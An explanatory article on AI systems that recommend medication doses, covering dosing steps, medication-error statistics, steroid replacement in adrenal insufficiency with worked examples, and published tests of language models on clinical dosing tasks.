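# Medication dosing recommendations by AI systems: safety evidence and clinician verification

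## How a drug dose is chosen and which AI systems recommend one

A dosing recommendation is advice on how much of a drug to take or give, by which route, how often and for how long, including any change to a dose already in use. For most of the twentieth century, this advice came from a handbook or a colleague. Some hospitals have used computers to suggest doses since the 1970s, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now offer such advice to anyone with a phone, including doctors renewing prescriptions and parents giving medicine at home. Clinician verification means that a qualified person checks the recommendation against the patient's data and a trusted source before anyone acts on it, a check that parents using these systems at home do not have.

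The harm from a wrong dose depends heavily on the drug and the patient. People with adrenal insufficiency, whose bodies make too little of the hormone cortisol, replace it with daily steroid tablets. They need a higher dose during illness, and too little can kill them within hours or days. Their usual dose, even if calculated correctly, is therefore dangerous once they develop a fever.

### The steps in a dose decision

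Choosing a dose starts with the indication, meaning the reason for treatment. Under the US label for apixaban, a tablet that prevents blood clots, an adult with a clot in the leg takes 10 mg twice a day for a week, then 5 mg twice a day. An adult with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes, starts at 5 mg twice a day. A dosing question that leaves out the indication therefore has no single right answer.

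The dose also depends on the drug's formulation and route. For example, the antifungal amphotericin B comes in a conventional form and a form enclosed in tiny fat particles. The usual dose of the fat-particle form is several times that of the conventional form, and a patient who gets the conventional form at the higher dose may die.

The dose also depends on patient data. For atrial fibrillation, the label halves the dose if a patient meets at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove) of at least 1.5 mg/dL. An 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg meets the first two, so she takes 2.5 mg twice a day. If she had a leg clot instead of atrial fibrillation, this rule would not apply and she would take the full dose.

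Her creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL looks normal but is misleading. Clinicians often estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft–Gault equation: (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for a woman. The result for her is about 36 mL a minute, perhaps a third of a healthy young adult's, and many drugs cleared by the kidneys need a lower dose at that level. Liver function matters too, though no equally simple equation estimates it. For many cancer drugs, the dose depends on body surface area, commonly calculated as the square root of (height in cm × weight in kg ÷ 3,600), which is about 1.8 square metres for someone 170 cm tall who weighs 70 kg. Other medicines can also raise or lower a drug's level. The antifungal itraconazole slows the removal of apixaban, so apixaban's label calls for halving a 5 mg dose when the two are taken together and advises against the combination for someone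 already on 2.5 mg.

The result is a starting dose, which the prescriber adjusts to the patient's response and keeps within limits. For example, at 15 mg per kilogram, an 80 kg teenager would get 1,200 mg of paracetamol (acetaminophen), but the usual cap on a single dose is 1,000 mg. Finally, the prescriber monitors the patient and repeats the process, since the right dose can change if the patient loses weight or their kidneys weaken.

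Each step in choosing a dose can fail separately. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) sorts prescription errors into 14 types to test language models on them. Only one type concerns the dosing regimen itself: too much in one dose or one day, a wrong interval, a wrong duration, or a failure to step down from a loading dose to a maintenance dose. Most of the others can make a prescription bad even when the dose is correct. For instance, two products may each be prescribed at an acceptable dose but both contain acetaminophen.

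### How much error a drug forgives

The therapeutic index is the ratio of a drug's harmful dose to its effective dose. A 20% dosing error rarely matters when this ratio is high. For example, a patient who takes 20% more amoxicillin than intended will usually notice nothing. The same percentage error can put the dose outside the useful range if the drug's therapeutic index is low.

Phenytoin, a drug for epilepsy, is the standard teaching case. The body can break down only so much of it in a day, so the blood level rises faster than the dose. At a steady dose the level is roughly K × D ÷ (V − D), where D is the daily dose, V is the most the body can break down in a day, and K is the level at which breakdown is at half its maximum rate. For a patient with V of 420 mg a day and K of 4 mg/L, 300 mg a day gives 10 mg/L, the bottom of the usual target range of 10 to 20. Raising the dose by 20%,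 to 360 mg, gives 24 mg/L. Lithium and digoxin also leave little room for dosing error, for other reasons.

The harm from a dosing error depends on its direction as well as its size. Taking slightly too much replacement steroid for a day does little harm, but failing to increase the dose during a serious infection can be fatal.

Tenfold dosing errors are easy to make and dangerous with almost any drug. British labelling for intravenous paracetamol gives a dose of 7.5 mg per kilogram for infants under 10 kg, so a 6 kg baby needs 45 mg. The solution contains 10 mg per millilitre, so the correct volume is 4.5 mL. If the prescriber writes 45 mg but the person drawing it up reads 45 mL, the baby gets 450 mg, ten times the intended dose, because each millilitre contains 10 mg. One vial may hold 100 mL, so the drug does not run out, and 45 mL fits in a large syringe. Confusing milligrams with micrograms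 causes a thousandfold error, which often produces an absurd quantity that somebody questions, but a tenfold error can still look like a plausible dose.

### Who checks a dose, and how often it is wrong

In a hospital, the prescriber checks the dose first, then a pharmacist reviews the order, and a nurse compares the label with the order before giving the drug. Sometimes a second nurse repeats the calculation. The patient is the last person who can catch an error, and is often the only one when taking a supermarket medicine at home.

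A medication error is a preventable event that may lead to inappropriate use of a drug or to harm, at any stage from prescribing to monitoring. An adverse drug event is an injury from treatment with a drug, with or without an error, so an unforeseeable first allergic reaction counts. These two definitions follow *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care*, the World Health Organization review by Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues (2024). A near miss is an error that does not reach the patient, either because someone notices it or by luck.

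The same review pooled 100 studies covering 487,162 patients and found that 5% suffered preventable harm from medication. About 53% of that harm occurred during ordering and prescribing. Errors are more common than injuries. *Prevalence and types of prescribing errors made by non-medical prescribers*, a review protocol of February 2026, cites earlier reviews that put the median error rate at 7% to 32% of medication orders, with wrong dosage or strength among the most frequent errors. Those reviews covered prescribing on paper, without AI. The range is wide partly because definitions of an error differ.

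*Economic analysis of the prevalence and burden of medication error* (2020) estimated that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year, 72% of them with little or no potential for harm. Prescribing accounted for 21.3% of the total and administration for 54.4%, according to a summary in Hospital Pharmacy Europe. The World Health Organization's figure for prescribing is higher, at 53%, but the global review behind it counted injuries, while the English study counted errors. If both figures are roughly right, prescribing errors are more likely than most medication errors to cause harm, which matters for any software that takes over the prescriber's work.

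### Four kinds of system

Clinical decision support is software that gives patient-specific information or advice to someone making a care decision, though the term also has a narrower legal meaning. Four kinds of system now recommend or check doses, and they differ most in the patient information they have.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based dose alert | The order, plus record fields such as age, weight and kidney function | A warning, a block or a standard dose | The prescriber while ordering, sometimes the pharmacist |
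| Pharmacological or statistical model | Past doses and their times, measured drug levels, weight, kidney function | A predicted drug level and the dose likely to reach a target | A pharmacist or specialist doctor |
| General chatbot | Whatever the user types or uploads; in some products, a linked medical record | A written answer | A patient, carer or clinician |
| Language model tied to a drug reference | The question, plus passages fetched from chosen sources | A written answer, usually with citations | Mostly clinicians |

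Rule-based alerts compare an order with stored limits. They are predictable, but prescribers often override them. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) found that prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital overrode 69% of the 199 alerts observed. Some of those overrides were no doubt correct. A tool can also propose a dose before the prescriber enters one. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* tested this approach in simulated prescribing, where 34 of 120 orders contained an error under current practice, compared with 8 of 120 with the tool. One of the two sets of drugs produced more errors than the other, but the tool's advantage held after the researchers adjusted for this. Prescribing is harder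 on real wards, where prescribers are interrupted and records are incomplete.

Model-informed dosing means choosing a dose with a mathematical model of how the drug moves through or acts on the body, fitted to the patient's measurements. It is commonly used for the antibiotic vancomycin. A patient's exposure over a day equals the daily dose divided by clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. If a typical patient of the same age and kidney function clears 4 litres an hour, 2,000 mg a day gives an exposure of 500 mg·h/L, inside the usual target of 400 to 600. If blood tests then point to a clearance of only 2.5 litres an hour, the exposure is actually 800, high enough to threaten the kidneys, and reducing the dose to 1,250 mg a day brings it back to 500. Most model-informed dosing programs combine the new measurements with the population average, so one unusual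 blood result moves the estimate only part of the way towards that result. Purely statistical versions use past records to fit the relationship between patient features and dose, without modelling physiology.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, AI systems trained on text that write their answers word by word. That process does not require the program to look up a dose, do the arithmetic separately or ask for a missing weight, although some products now do all of these. People's questions often leave out details needed to choose a dose. "How many pills of ibuprofen can I take?", one of 200 real patient questions used in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), gives no tablet strength, age, kidney function or list of other medicines. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models* (Aydin, Karabacak and colleagues, 2025)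 treated the lack of individual patient data as a basic barrier to personal advice. More users can now share that data with a chatbot. In July 2026 OpenAI widened access to a ChatGPT feature that links medical records, and Anthropic's Claude can connect to some users' records, according to *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* in Becker's Hospital Review. If a user has not linked a record, the answer still depends on the details they mention.

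A language model connected to a drug reference first searches a defined set of sources, then writes its answer from what it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, by Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, describes two examples: ClinicalKey AI, which draws on the publisher Elsevier's books and journals, and OpenEvidence, a US service for clinicians with access to several major medical journals. The publisher can update the sources without retraining the model. Doximity (2026), a network for US doctors, advertises a "deterministic drug reference" in its chatbot, meaning a lookup that returns the same entry every time. Retrieval helps the model find information about the drug, but the model can still misapply that information to the patient.

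Other systems have patient records but no drug reference. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the coded records of real patients in north-west England, which covered much of each patient's history. The model had no access to the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference, so it relied on its training for information about the drugs. It returned a yes-or-no flag, a probability, a list of problems and proposed changes for a clinician to judge.

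### How many people use them

AI use is now common among US doctors. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in early 2026. Of those who answered the question, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care. OpenEvidence's own figures, carried by the Miami Herald, are that more than half of US physicians use it regularly and that they asked it 30 million questions in one month of 2026. Bagla and colleagues found that 36 of 54 hospital clinicians at a large teaching hospital in Atlanta used AI in their work in August and September 2025. Of the 54, 28 mainly used OpenEvidence and 4 mainly used ChatGPT. Most users turned to AI in under a quarter of patient encounters.

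These surveys do not separate dosing from other questions. The closest figures come from the consultancy Bain, reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors use search more than AI for drug information*. Bain found that 57% of doctors use AI at least occasionally for queries about medicines, compared with 94% who use a search engine, and that only 3% call AI very impactful in their treatment decisions. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a small trial of a clinical assistant, doctors and students marked 36 of 90 diary entries as involving medication details. Pharmacists were warier in *Assessing Pharmacists’ Use and Perception of AI Chatbots in Pharmacy Practice* (Li, Sheehan and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 194 of them in early 2024. Three-quarters said they were unlikely to base a patient-care decision on a chatbot. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and the tools and how people use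 them have changed since.

Estimates of how many people use AI for health information depend on the question asked. KFF (2026), a health policy research group, found in May 2026 that 29% of US adults did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026), a Harris poll for Merck Manuals, found that 62% had ever done so, counting voice assistants such as Siri, and that 26% had asked about side effects or dosage. Nine in ten users said they check what they read, but only 41% named a health professional as one of the ways they check.

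In a survey by the digital-health firm Rock Health, 18% of the users who acted on a chatbot's health answer adjusted their medication, according to EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*. Their doctors may never hear about it. In the AMA survey, 29% of physicians said no patient had ever mentioned using AI.

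## Steroid replacement in adrenal insufficiency: what a safe dose change must contain

The adrenal glands make cortisol and aldosterone. Cortisol helps to keep up blood pressure and blood sugar and limits inflammation. A healthy adult makes roughly 10 to 15 mg of it a day, mostly in the early morning. Illness and injury raise the output. Lousada, Mendonca and Bachega (2021), in *Adrenal crisis and mortality rate in adrenal insufficiency and congenital adrenal hyperplasia*, put the response to major surgery at 75 to 100 mg a day. Aldosterone makes the kidneys get rid of potassium and hold on to salt, which keeps enough fluid in the blood vessels.

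Different signals control cortisol and aldosterone. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, prompts the pituitary gland to release ACTH, a hormone that stimulates the adrenals to make cortisol. Rising cortisol then inhibits both the hypothalamus and the pituitary. Aldosterone depends mainly on renin, an enzyme that the kidneys release when blood pressure or volume drops.

The hormones a patient lacks therefore depend on where the fault is. In primary adrenal insufficiency, the adrenals fail, most often because the immune system attacks them (Addison's disease), and the patient usually lacks both cortisol and aldosterone. In central adrenal insufficiency, also called secondary, the pituitary or hypothalamus fails. Cortisol falls, but renin still works and aldosterone production is largely preserved. Long treatment with high-dose steroids can also shut down the patient's own cortisol production.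 *Adrenal Insufficiency in Adults* (2025), a review in JAMA, describes this steroid-induced form as common and the other two as rare, affecting fewer than 279 people in a million.

According to the same review, all adults with adrenal insufficiency need a glucocorticoid, a steroid that replaces cortisol, typically 15 to 25 mg of hydrocortisone or 3 to 5 mg of prednisone a day. Patients with primary disease also need a mineralocorticoid to replace aldosterone, nearly always fludrocortisone at 0.05 to 0.3 mg a day. Hydrocortisone wears off within 8 to 12 hours, so patients split the daily dose into two or three parts and take the largest on waking.

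### What guides each adjustment

No blood test gives the right hydrocortisone dose, so prescribers rely largely on symptoms, which are ambiguous. Hamidi, Auchus and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid reduction after starting crinecerfont in adult patients with classic CAH*, list fatigue, headache, aching joints and nausea as signs of both too little steroid and steroid withdrawal, which can affect a patient whose dose is falling but still adequate. A patient with too little steroid needs more, but one in withdrawal may only need time. Hamidi and colleagues suspect a true shortage more readily when the dose is under 20 mg a day.

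Fludrocortisone has clearer markers. Dizziness on standing, salt craving, low sodium, high potassium and high renin suggest too low a dose, while swelling, high blood pressure, low potassium and suppressed renin suggest too high a dose. No formula links the doses of the two drugs. Hydrocortisone has some mineralocorticoid effect, so in theory a patient taking more of it should need less fludrocortisone. *Mineralocorticoid effects of fludrocortisone and hydrocortisone in primary adrenal insufficiency* (Ekman, Quinkler and colleagues, 2025) found virtually no correlation (0.002) between the two doses in 670 European registry patients. Fludrocortisone doses ranged from 0 to 0.3 mg a day, and the combined mineralocorticoid effect of the two drugs did not correlate with blood pressure, sodium or potassium. The registry had no renin results, so some of those doses may have been appropriate for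 reasons the data could not show.

In congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited enzyme defect blocks cortisol production. The pituitary responds by releasing more ACTH, which drives the adrenals to overproduce androgens (male-type sex hormones). Glucocorticoid treatment therefore has to restrain androgens as well as replace cortisol, which often takes a higher dose than replacement alone. Hamidi and colleagues suggest keeping one androgen, androstenedione, at about 1 to 1.5 times the upper limit of normal before the morning tablet, or within the normal range after it. For another marker, 17-hydroxyprogesterone, a normal result may mean that the patient is taking too much steroid, and software that treats every normal result as reassuring would miss this. The timing of the blood test also matters. Nokoff, Fechner and colleagues (2026) note in *Glucocorticoid reduction after starting crinecerfont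 in pediatric patients* that both markers can shift by more than 60% within two hours of a dose.

### Three dose changes, with numbers

For example, a woman with Addison's disease takes 20 mg of hydrocortisone a day, as 10 mg on waking, 5 mg at midday and 5 mg in the late afternoon. When she has flu and a temperature of 38.4 °C, she needs stress dosing, a temporary increase in glucocorticoid that imitates the extra cortisol a healthy body would make. Under Lousada and colleagues' rule, she doubles each dose because her temperature is above 38 °C, for a total of 40 mg a day. If it rose above 39 °C, she would triple each dose, for 60 mg a day. She continues the higher dose until she recovers, usually two or three days, then returns to 20 mg over a day or two.

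If a patient taking 40 mg of hydrocortisone tablets starts vomiting, the tablets may do nothing because she cannot absorb them. She then needs medical help and 100 mg of hydrocortisone injected into a muscle or under the skin. Without the injection, she risks adrenal crisis, a collapse of blood pressure that can kill. Advice to double the dose can therefore be correct at first but become dangerous within hours, so it must say when tablets are no longer enough. The injection also needs to be given quickly. *Identifying Knowledge Gaps in Individuals With Primary Adrenal Insufficiency* (Ross, Llahana and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 38% of patients who injected themselves immediately ended up in hospital, compared with 73% of those who waited for a professional to do it.

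The second patient is a man with congenital adrenal hyperplasia who for years took 10 mg of hydrocortisone three times a day. His sick-day rule was to double it, to 60 mg a day. He then starts crinecerfont, a new drug that lowers ACTH and so controls androgens with less steroid, and over some months his doctor reduces his hydrocortisone to 15 mg a day. Doubling now gives him 30 mg, which he used to take when he was well, and tripling gives 45 mg. For illness, Hamidi and colleagues advise 30 to 50 mg per square metre of body surface, or about 50 to 100 mg a day, in doses every six to eight hours.

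The timing is also a problem, because if his last dose is now at 2 pm, multiplying each dose still leaves him without cover through a feverish night. The new advice is expert opinion from a panel convened by crinecerfont's maker, and it is not perfectly consistent, since the sample instruction of 10 to 20 mg every six to eight hours allows anywhere from 30 to 80 mg a day. But the panel's link to the manufacturer doesn't affect the arithmetic behind the warning, because multiplying a smaller usual dose gives a smaller sick-day dose.

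In the third case, a patient with primary disease switches from hydrocortisone to dexamethasone, a much stronger and longer-acting steroid. The conversion table on the medical calculator website MDCalc equates 20 mg of hydrocortisone with 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, but only for anti-inflammatory strength. Dexamethasone has almost no mineralocorticoid effect, whereas 20 mg of hydrocortisone has about the same mineralocorticoid effect as 0.1 mg of fludrocortisone, according to MDCalc. If the patient also takes 0.1 mg of fludrocortisone, the switch removes half of the total effect. Ekman and colleagues give a fludrocortisone equivalent of 0.05 mg for 20 mg of hydrocortisone in their introduction, which would make the loss a third, but later use potency figures that imply about 0.1 mg. With either estimate, someone must check blood pressure, sodium and potassium after the switch, and may have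 to raise the fludrocortisone dose. In Ekman's registry, 65 of the 670 patients took hydrocortisone without fludrocortisone. Switching such a patient to dexamethasone would remove all the mineralocorticoid effect their treatment had supplied.

Sources disagree even on the glucocorticoid half of the conversion. Hamidi and colleagues rate dexamethasone as 60 to 80 times as potent as hydrocortisone, while the MDCalc table implies 27 times. By their factor, 0.75 mg of dexamethasone is equivalent to 45 to 60 mg of hydrocortisone, two to three times what the patient was taking before. They also consider dexamethasone unsuitable for stress dosing, so after the switch the patient needs a new sick-day plan that uses a drug other than dexamethasone.

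### A checklist for any recommendation

Each case goes wrong when a particular fact is missing, and a doctor, pharmacist or chatbot has to find out these facts before recommending a dose change.

| What to ask | Why the dose depends on it |
|---|---|
| Which type of adrenal insufficiency? | Fludrocortisone is for primary disease; congenital adrenal hyperplasia adds androgen targets |
| Which steroids, at what strength and times, in what formulation? | The sick-day dose starts from the usual one, and slow-release hydrocortisone does not suit sick days |
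| Any recent dose change or new medicine? | Crinecerfont may have led to a lower base dose; the epilepsy drug carbamazepine speeds the breakdown of prednisone |
| What is happening now: fever, vomiting, diarrhoea, injury, surgery, labour? | This decides between no change, more tablets, and an injection |
| For a child, what height and weight? | Children's doses go by body surface area |
| What are the latest blood pressure, sodium, potassium and renin? | These guide fludrocortisone, especially after a change of steroid |
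| Is there an injection kit, and someone who can use it? | Advice to inject is useless without one |

The answer must therefore give the drug, the amount and time of each dose, and the daily total in milligrams, because "double it" hides the problem in the second case. It must also include how long the increase lasts, how to reduce the dose afterwards, and when to inject and call for help. It must cover fludrocortisone even if that dose stays the same. (Above about 40 or 50 mg a day, depending on the source, hydrocortisone supplies enough mineralocorticoid effect by itself.) If the patient is harmed because the advice leaves any of this out, that is an error of omission. Harm from a wrong instruction, such as to take 0.75 mg of dexamethasone as a like-for-like swap, is an error of commission.

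### Too little harms in days, too much over years

Doubling a 20 mg daily dose of hydrocortisone for three days adds 60 mg in total. A daily dose that is 5 mg too high adds 1,825 mg in a year, and some patients stay on such a dose for decades. The lasting harms of overdosing, such as weight gain, diabetes, thin bones and heart disease, come from this prolonged excess rather than from brief doubling. In children, it also affects height. Nokoff and colleagues cite a long-term study of congenital adrenal hyperplasia in which each extra 1 mg per square metre a day was associated with 0.37 cm less adult height, so a child kept at 15 mg per square metre a day instead of 10 might end up nearly 2 cm shorter.

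It is uncertain how often underdosing during illness is fatal. Stokland, Breivik and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and outcomes of adrenal crisis in primary adrenal insufficiency*, followed 1,040 Norwegian patients through hospital records from 2000 to 2023. After diagnosis, patients had 3.2 full crises per 100 person-years. Across 1,754 admissions for a crisis or the start of one, the researchers attributed only five deaths to the crisis itself. An earlier German study that Lousada and colleagues describe found that about 6% of crises were fatal. The Norwegian figure leaves out people who died before reaching hospital, and specialists in Norway follow nearly all such patients for life. The low death rate therefore probably reflects prompt treatment more than the mildness of the condition.

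The usual daily dose made no difference to crisis risk in Norway, though very few adults there took less than 15 mg. Failure to raise the dose seems to matter more. Records showed some extra steroid before arrival in half the admissions of people who already knew their diagnosis, and none in 36%. In a test of AI advice, a sick-day dose 20 mg too low is therefore a worse mistake than one 20 mg too high, but a score based on distance from the correct dose would treat them as equal. An everyday dose that is too high deserves a heavier penalty than an emergency dose that is too high, because the patient may take the everyday dose for forty years.

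### Why accuracy is hard to score

Scoring also needs a correct answer, and the trial evidence for stress doses is thin. NICE's *Adrenal Insufficiency* (2024), a draft evidence review for England's guideline body, found only one randomised trial of extra steroid during physical stress. The trial enrolled 17 men who had central adrenal insufficiency after months on prednisone and were having major surgery. It compared hydrocortisone with saline, each given on top of their usual tablets, and measured blood pressure and pulse. These results are of little use for choosing a dose for a woman with Addison's disease who has flu at home.

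The reviewers had to rely on eight existing guidelines and graded how rigorously each had been developed. A British and a Spanish guideline each scored 0% for rigour, and an international one scored 11%. *Clinical Unmet Needs in the Treatment of Adrenal Crisis* also describes stress-dose recommendations as mostly empirical. In *Adrenal insufficiency and stress*, Htut, Martin and Meeran (2024) argue that sick-day rules need evidence. They note that excess steroid may contribute to these patients' higher rate of death from heart disease.

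Experts recommend different doses because they have so little evidence to go on. During the pandemic, *Endocrinology in the time of COVID-19* suggested 20 mg of hydrocortisone every six hours for patients with the infection, while *Adrenal Insufficiency and Glucocorticoid Use During the COVID-19 Pandemic* suggested 40 mg in the morning and 20 mg in the afternoon. Ross and colleagues describe the usual British sick-day rule as doubling or otherwise increasing the dose, to at least 40 mg a day. The table applies each recommendation to an adult who normally takes 15 mg a day and has a fever of 38.5 °C.

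| Source of the advice | Hydrocortisone per day |
|---|---|
| Lousada and colleagues: double above 38 °C | 30 mg |
| Ross and colleagues: increase, to at least 40 mg | 40 mg |
| Ameida and Mendonca, for COVID-19 | 60 mg, plus 20 mg at night if severely tired |
| *Endocrinology in the time of COVID-19* | 80 mg |
| Hamidi and colleagues, for patients whose dose fell on crinecerfont | About 50 to 100 mg |

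Some of the variation is justified, since COVID-19 often causes continuous high fever. Even so, a chatbot that answered "45 mg" would be judged correct by the second row and wrong by the last. Opinion also differs on emotional stress. Some guidelines advise against raising the dose for it, but *Acute Adrenal Insufficiency Caused by Mental Stress* reports a patient who developed acute adrenal insufficiency after a grandfather's death. For children's everyday dose, Nokoff and colleagues contrast a guideline figure of about 8 mg per square metre for primary adrenal insufficiency in general with 10 to 15 mg for congenital adrenal hyperplasia, where androgens need to be suppressed.

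A fair test would specify its guideline in advance, accept a range of doses, and separately score the few points on which nearly everyone agrees: a patient with a fever must not stay on the usual dose, and one who cannot keep tablets down needs an injection.

### How well doctors, patients and hospitals do

In *A national survey of Brazilian endocrinologists’ practices in educating patients*, Vieira Neto, Moraes and Taboada (2025) asked 280 endocrinologists ten multiple-choice questions. The average score was 63.3%. The endocrinologists did best on steroid cover for a caesarean section, which 87.9% answered correctly. The most dangerous error was about self-injection, which 41.1% said patients should not learn, contrary to the guideline.

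The researchers sorted wrong answers into harmful and harmless, which is sensible and could be done in any AI test. But their sorting seems too lenient for one question, about a patient with vomiting and diarrhoea who brought up her prednisone five minutes after taking it. The correct answer is an injection. The researchers classed doubling or tripling the tablets as harmless, although she cannot keep tablets down. Their breakdown of answers by years since graduation implies that about 36% of the specialists chose to increase the tablets. Counting that answer as harmful would raise the share giving a dangerous answer from about 6% to about 42%. The respondents were recruited through WhatsApp groups and may not represent Brazilian specialists in general.

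Patients do somewhat worse. Ross and colleagues asked 286 people with primary adrenal insufficiency, 239 in Britain and 47 in South Africa, how they would change their dose in eight situations. Overall, 72% answered correctly for infection, 54% for vomiting, 52% for fever and 20% for surgery. British patients averaged 49% correct and South African patients 34%. About a third of all the patients had had an adrenal crisis in the past year. Nearly all the British patients had an injection kit, compared with about a third of the South Africans. The British patients all came from a support group, so patients in general may know less.

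These surveys provide a low standard for judging AI systems. A chatbot that scored 70% on the Brazilian questions would outscore the average specialist who took part but still give wrong advice three times in ten.

*Improving Medication Safety for Patients with Adrenal Insufficiency* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newborn with congenital adrenal hyperplasia at a children's hospital in Seattle who was prescribed a third of the right hydrocortisone dose, with no written sick-day instructions. At one month old, the baby was hospitalized with blood salt levels consistent with adrenal crisis. Such errors are hard to see because the doses are so small. *Approach to the Child and Adolescent With Adrenal Insufficiency* (Patti, Zucconi and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-month-old on 1 mg, 1 mg and 0.5 mg a day. A third of that total is 0.8 mg, so the error would be less than 2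 mg. Pharmacies can also make mistakes when filling a correct prescription. Patti and colleagues cite a finding that up to a quarter of specially prepared batches of hydrocortisone had the wrong strength or label.

The Seattle team responded by changing the record system. An alert now appears wherever staff open the chart of a child whose problem list includes adrenal insufficiency, and they can bring up the stress-dose plan from it by moving the mouse. The order form for oral hydrocortisone defaults to three doses a day and requires the prescriber to write stress-dose instructions. Families get a plan marked green for ordinary days, yellow for moderate stress and red for emergencies. Among the sickest children in the emergency department, the share who got less than the recommended emergency dose fell from 21% to 13.9%.

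The study had no comparison hospital, and Seattle switched to a new record system in the same month that the alert went live, so other changes may explain some of the improvement. The median emergency visit also got about half an hour longer. The interventions put the diagnosis where people would see it and made one checklist item compulsory, without any complex calculation. About one in seven very sick children still got too little steroid.

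### Tests of AI advice on adrenal disease

Most published tests of chatbots on adrenal disease concern adrenal incidentalomas, which are lumps found by chance on a scan, rather than steroid replacement. *Artificial intelligence in endocrine practice* compares ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the care of these lumps and concludes that human oversight remains essential. *Assessing the informatics utility of artificial intelligence chatbots* put patients' and doctors' questions about them to four chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old models, and graded the answers for accuracy, quality, invented content and readability. Such studies can show whether a chatbot explains an adrenal condition correctly and clearly enough for a patient to follow, but not whether it would ask about vomiting before recommending tablets or notice that a patient's base dose had changed.

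Mathematical models of cortisol come closer to dosing. *Modelling oral adrenal cortisol support* (2020) used patient measurements to choose an oral stress dose for COVID-19, a rare case of a model informing sick-day advice. Two 2026 papers address everyday replacement. *Model Predictive Controller to Regulate Cortisol Levels in Individuals With Adrenal Insufficiency* simulates six days on 20 mg and on 25 mg of hydrocortisone and proposes a controller, software that keeps recalculating the dose to hold cortisol near a target. *Model-Based Cortisol Replacement Strategies for Patients With Adrenal Insufficiency* checks a similar model against published data from patients with primary adrenal insufficiency. Agreement with past measurements is a reasonable start, but it does not show that patients dosed this way would do better.

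One direct test of a language model exists, and the model failed it. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real requests that family doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The AI system works as an agent that searches a realistic copy of the patient's record, places orders and writes up a plan. It passes a task only if it gets every graded step right.

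The adrenal task concerns a 69-year-old woman who takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day and wrote in about fatigue, poor appetite, a fast heartbeat and unstable blood pressure. The agent must identify her type of adrenal insufficiency, judge whether her steroid replacement is adequate and write a plan. She has the central form, so she still produces aldosterone. Her specialists had attributed the condition to long-term steroid eye drops and opioids. In the run that Liu and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found her diagnoses, medicines and blood results. It then diagnosed Addison's disease from a high renin level and recommended starting fludrocortisone.

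She did not need it, and it could have raised her blood pressure, lowered her potassium and overloaded her with fluid. She already had high blood pressure. Her record also gave good reasons to doubt the new diagnosis. Her aldosterone was 37 ng/dL, which is not low, whereas failing adrenals would make very little. She was also taking valsartan, a blood-pressure drug that raises renin by itself. The model got the first question on the checklist wrong, which was the type of adrenal insufficiency, and everything after it followed from that error. The plan also called for an urgent heart referral that the model never ordered.

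Liu and colleagues chose this run to illustrate failure, so it shows that such an error can happen, but not how often. Across their endocrinology tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 36% of attempts, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2026, completed nearly 60%. Both rarely reached a flatly wrong conclusion like this one. More often, they were on the right track but left out something the graders required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In steroid replacement, these details keep sick patients out of hospital.

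## Language models on dose calculations with one right answer

Some dosing questions have one right answer, unlike the choice of treatment plan for a tired patient with adrenal insufficiency, on which two specialists may reasonably differ. Once everyone accepts a rule, arithmetic determines how many millilitres to draw up or how much of one steroid replaces another, and anyone can check the result. Researchers have used such questions to measure how often language models get a dose wrong and to find the step where the error occurs.

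### From the patient's details to a dose

In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) asked nurses and language models how many millilitres of the painkiller dipyrone to give a child weighing 10 kg. The doctor had ordered 10 mg per kilogram, and the bottle contained 1.25 g in 5 mL.

A model has to identify the weight, the order and the strength of the medicine. It then multiplies the weight by the dose per kilogram, which here gives 100 mg. It must use consistent units, so 1.25 g becomes 1,250 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg. Dividing 100 mg by 250 mg per millilitre gives 0.4 mL. Finally, the answer must make clear to the nurse that 0.4 mL is one dose, not a day's supply.

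Unless it is connected to other software, a language model works through a dose calculation in a single stream of text. It predicts each word from the text so far, including the numbers it has already written. A wrong value near the start therefore usually carries through to the dose, and the sentences around it read as smoothly as they would if the value were correct.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found that when a patient's notes covered several visits, models sometimes took blood results from the wrong hospital admission. Models can also miss a fact that the notes only imply. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, describe a model that noted a patient was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but recorded no high cholesterol, so it calculated the patient's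 heart-risk score as 4 instead of 5.

A model without a reference has to recall the rule from its training, and it may make one up. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* reports that several models invented drug names and dosages when they answered obscure questions from China's pharmacist licensing exam. (A related preprint, Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Drug or Pokémon?*, concerns whether models can spot an invented drug, not whether they get doses right.)

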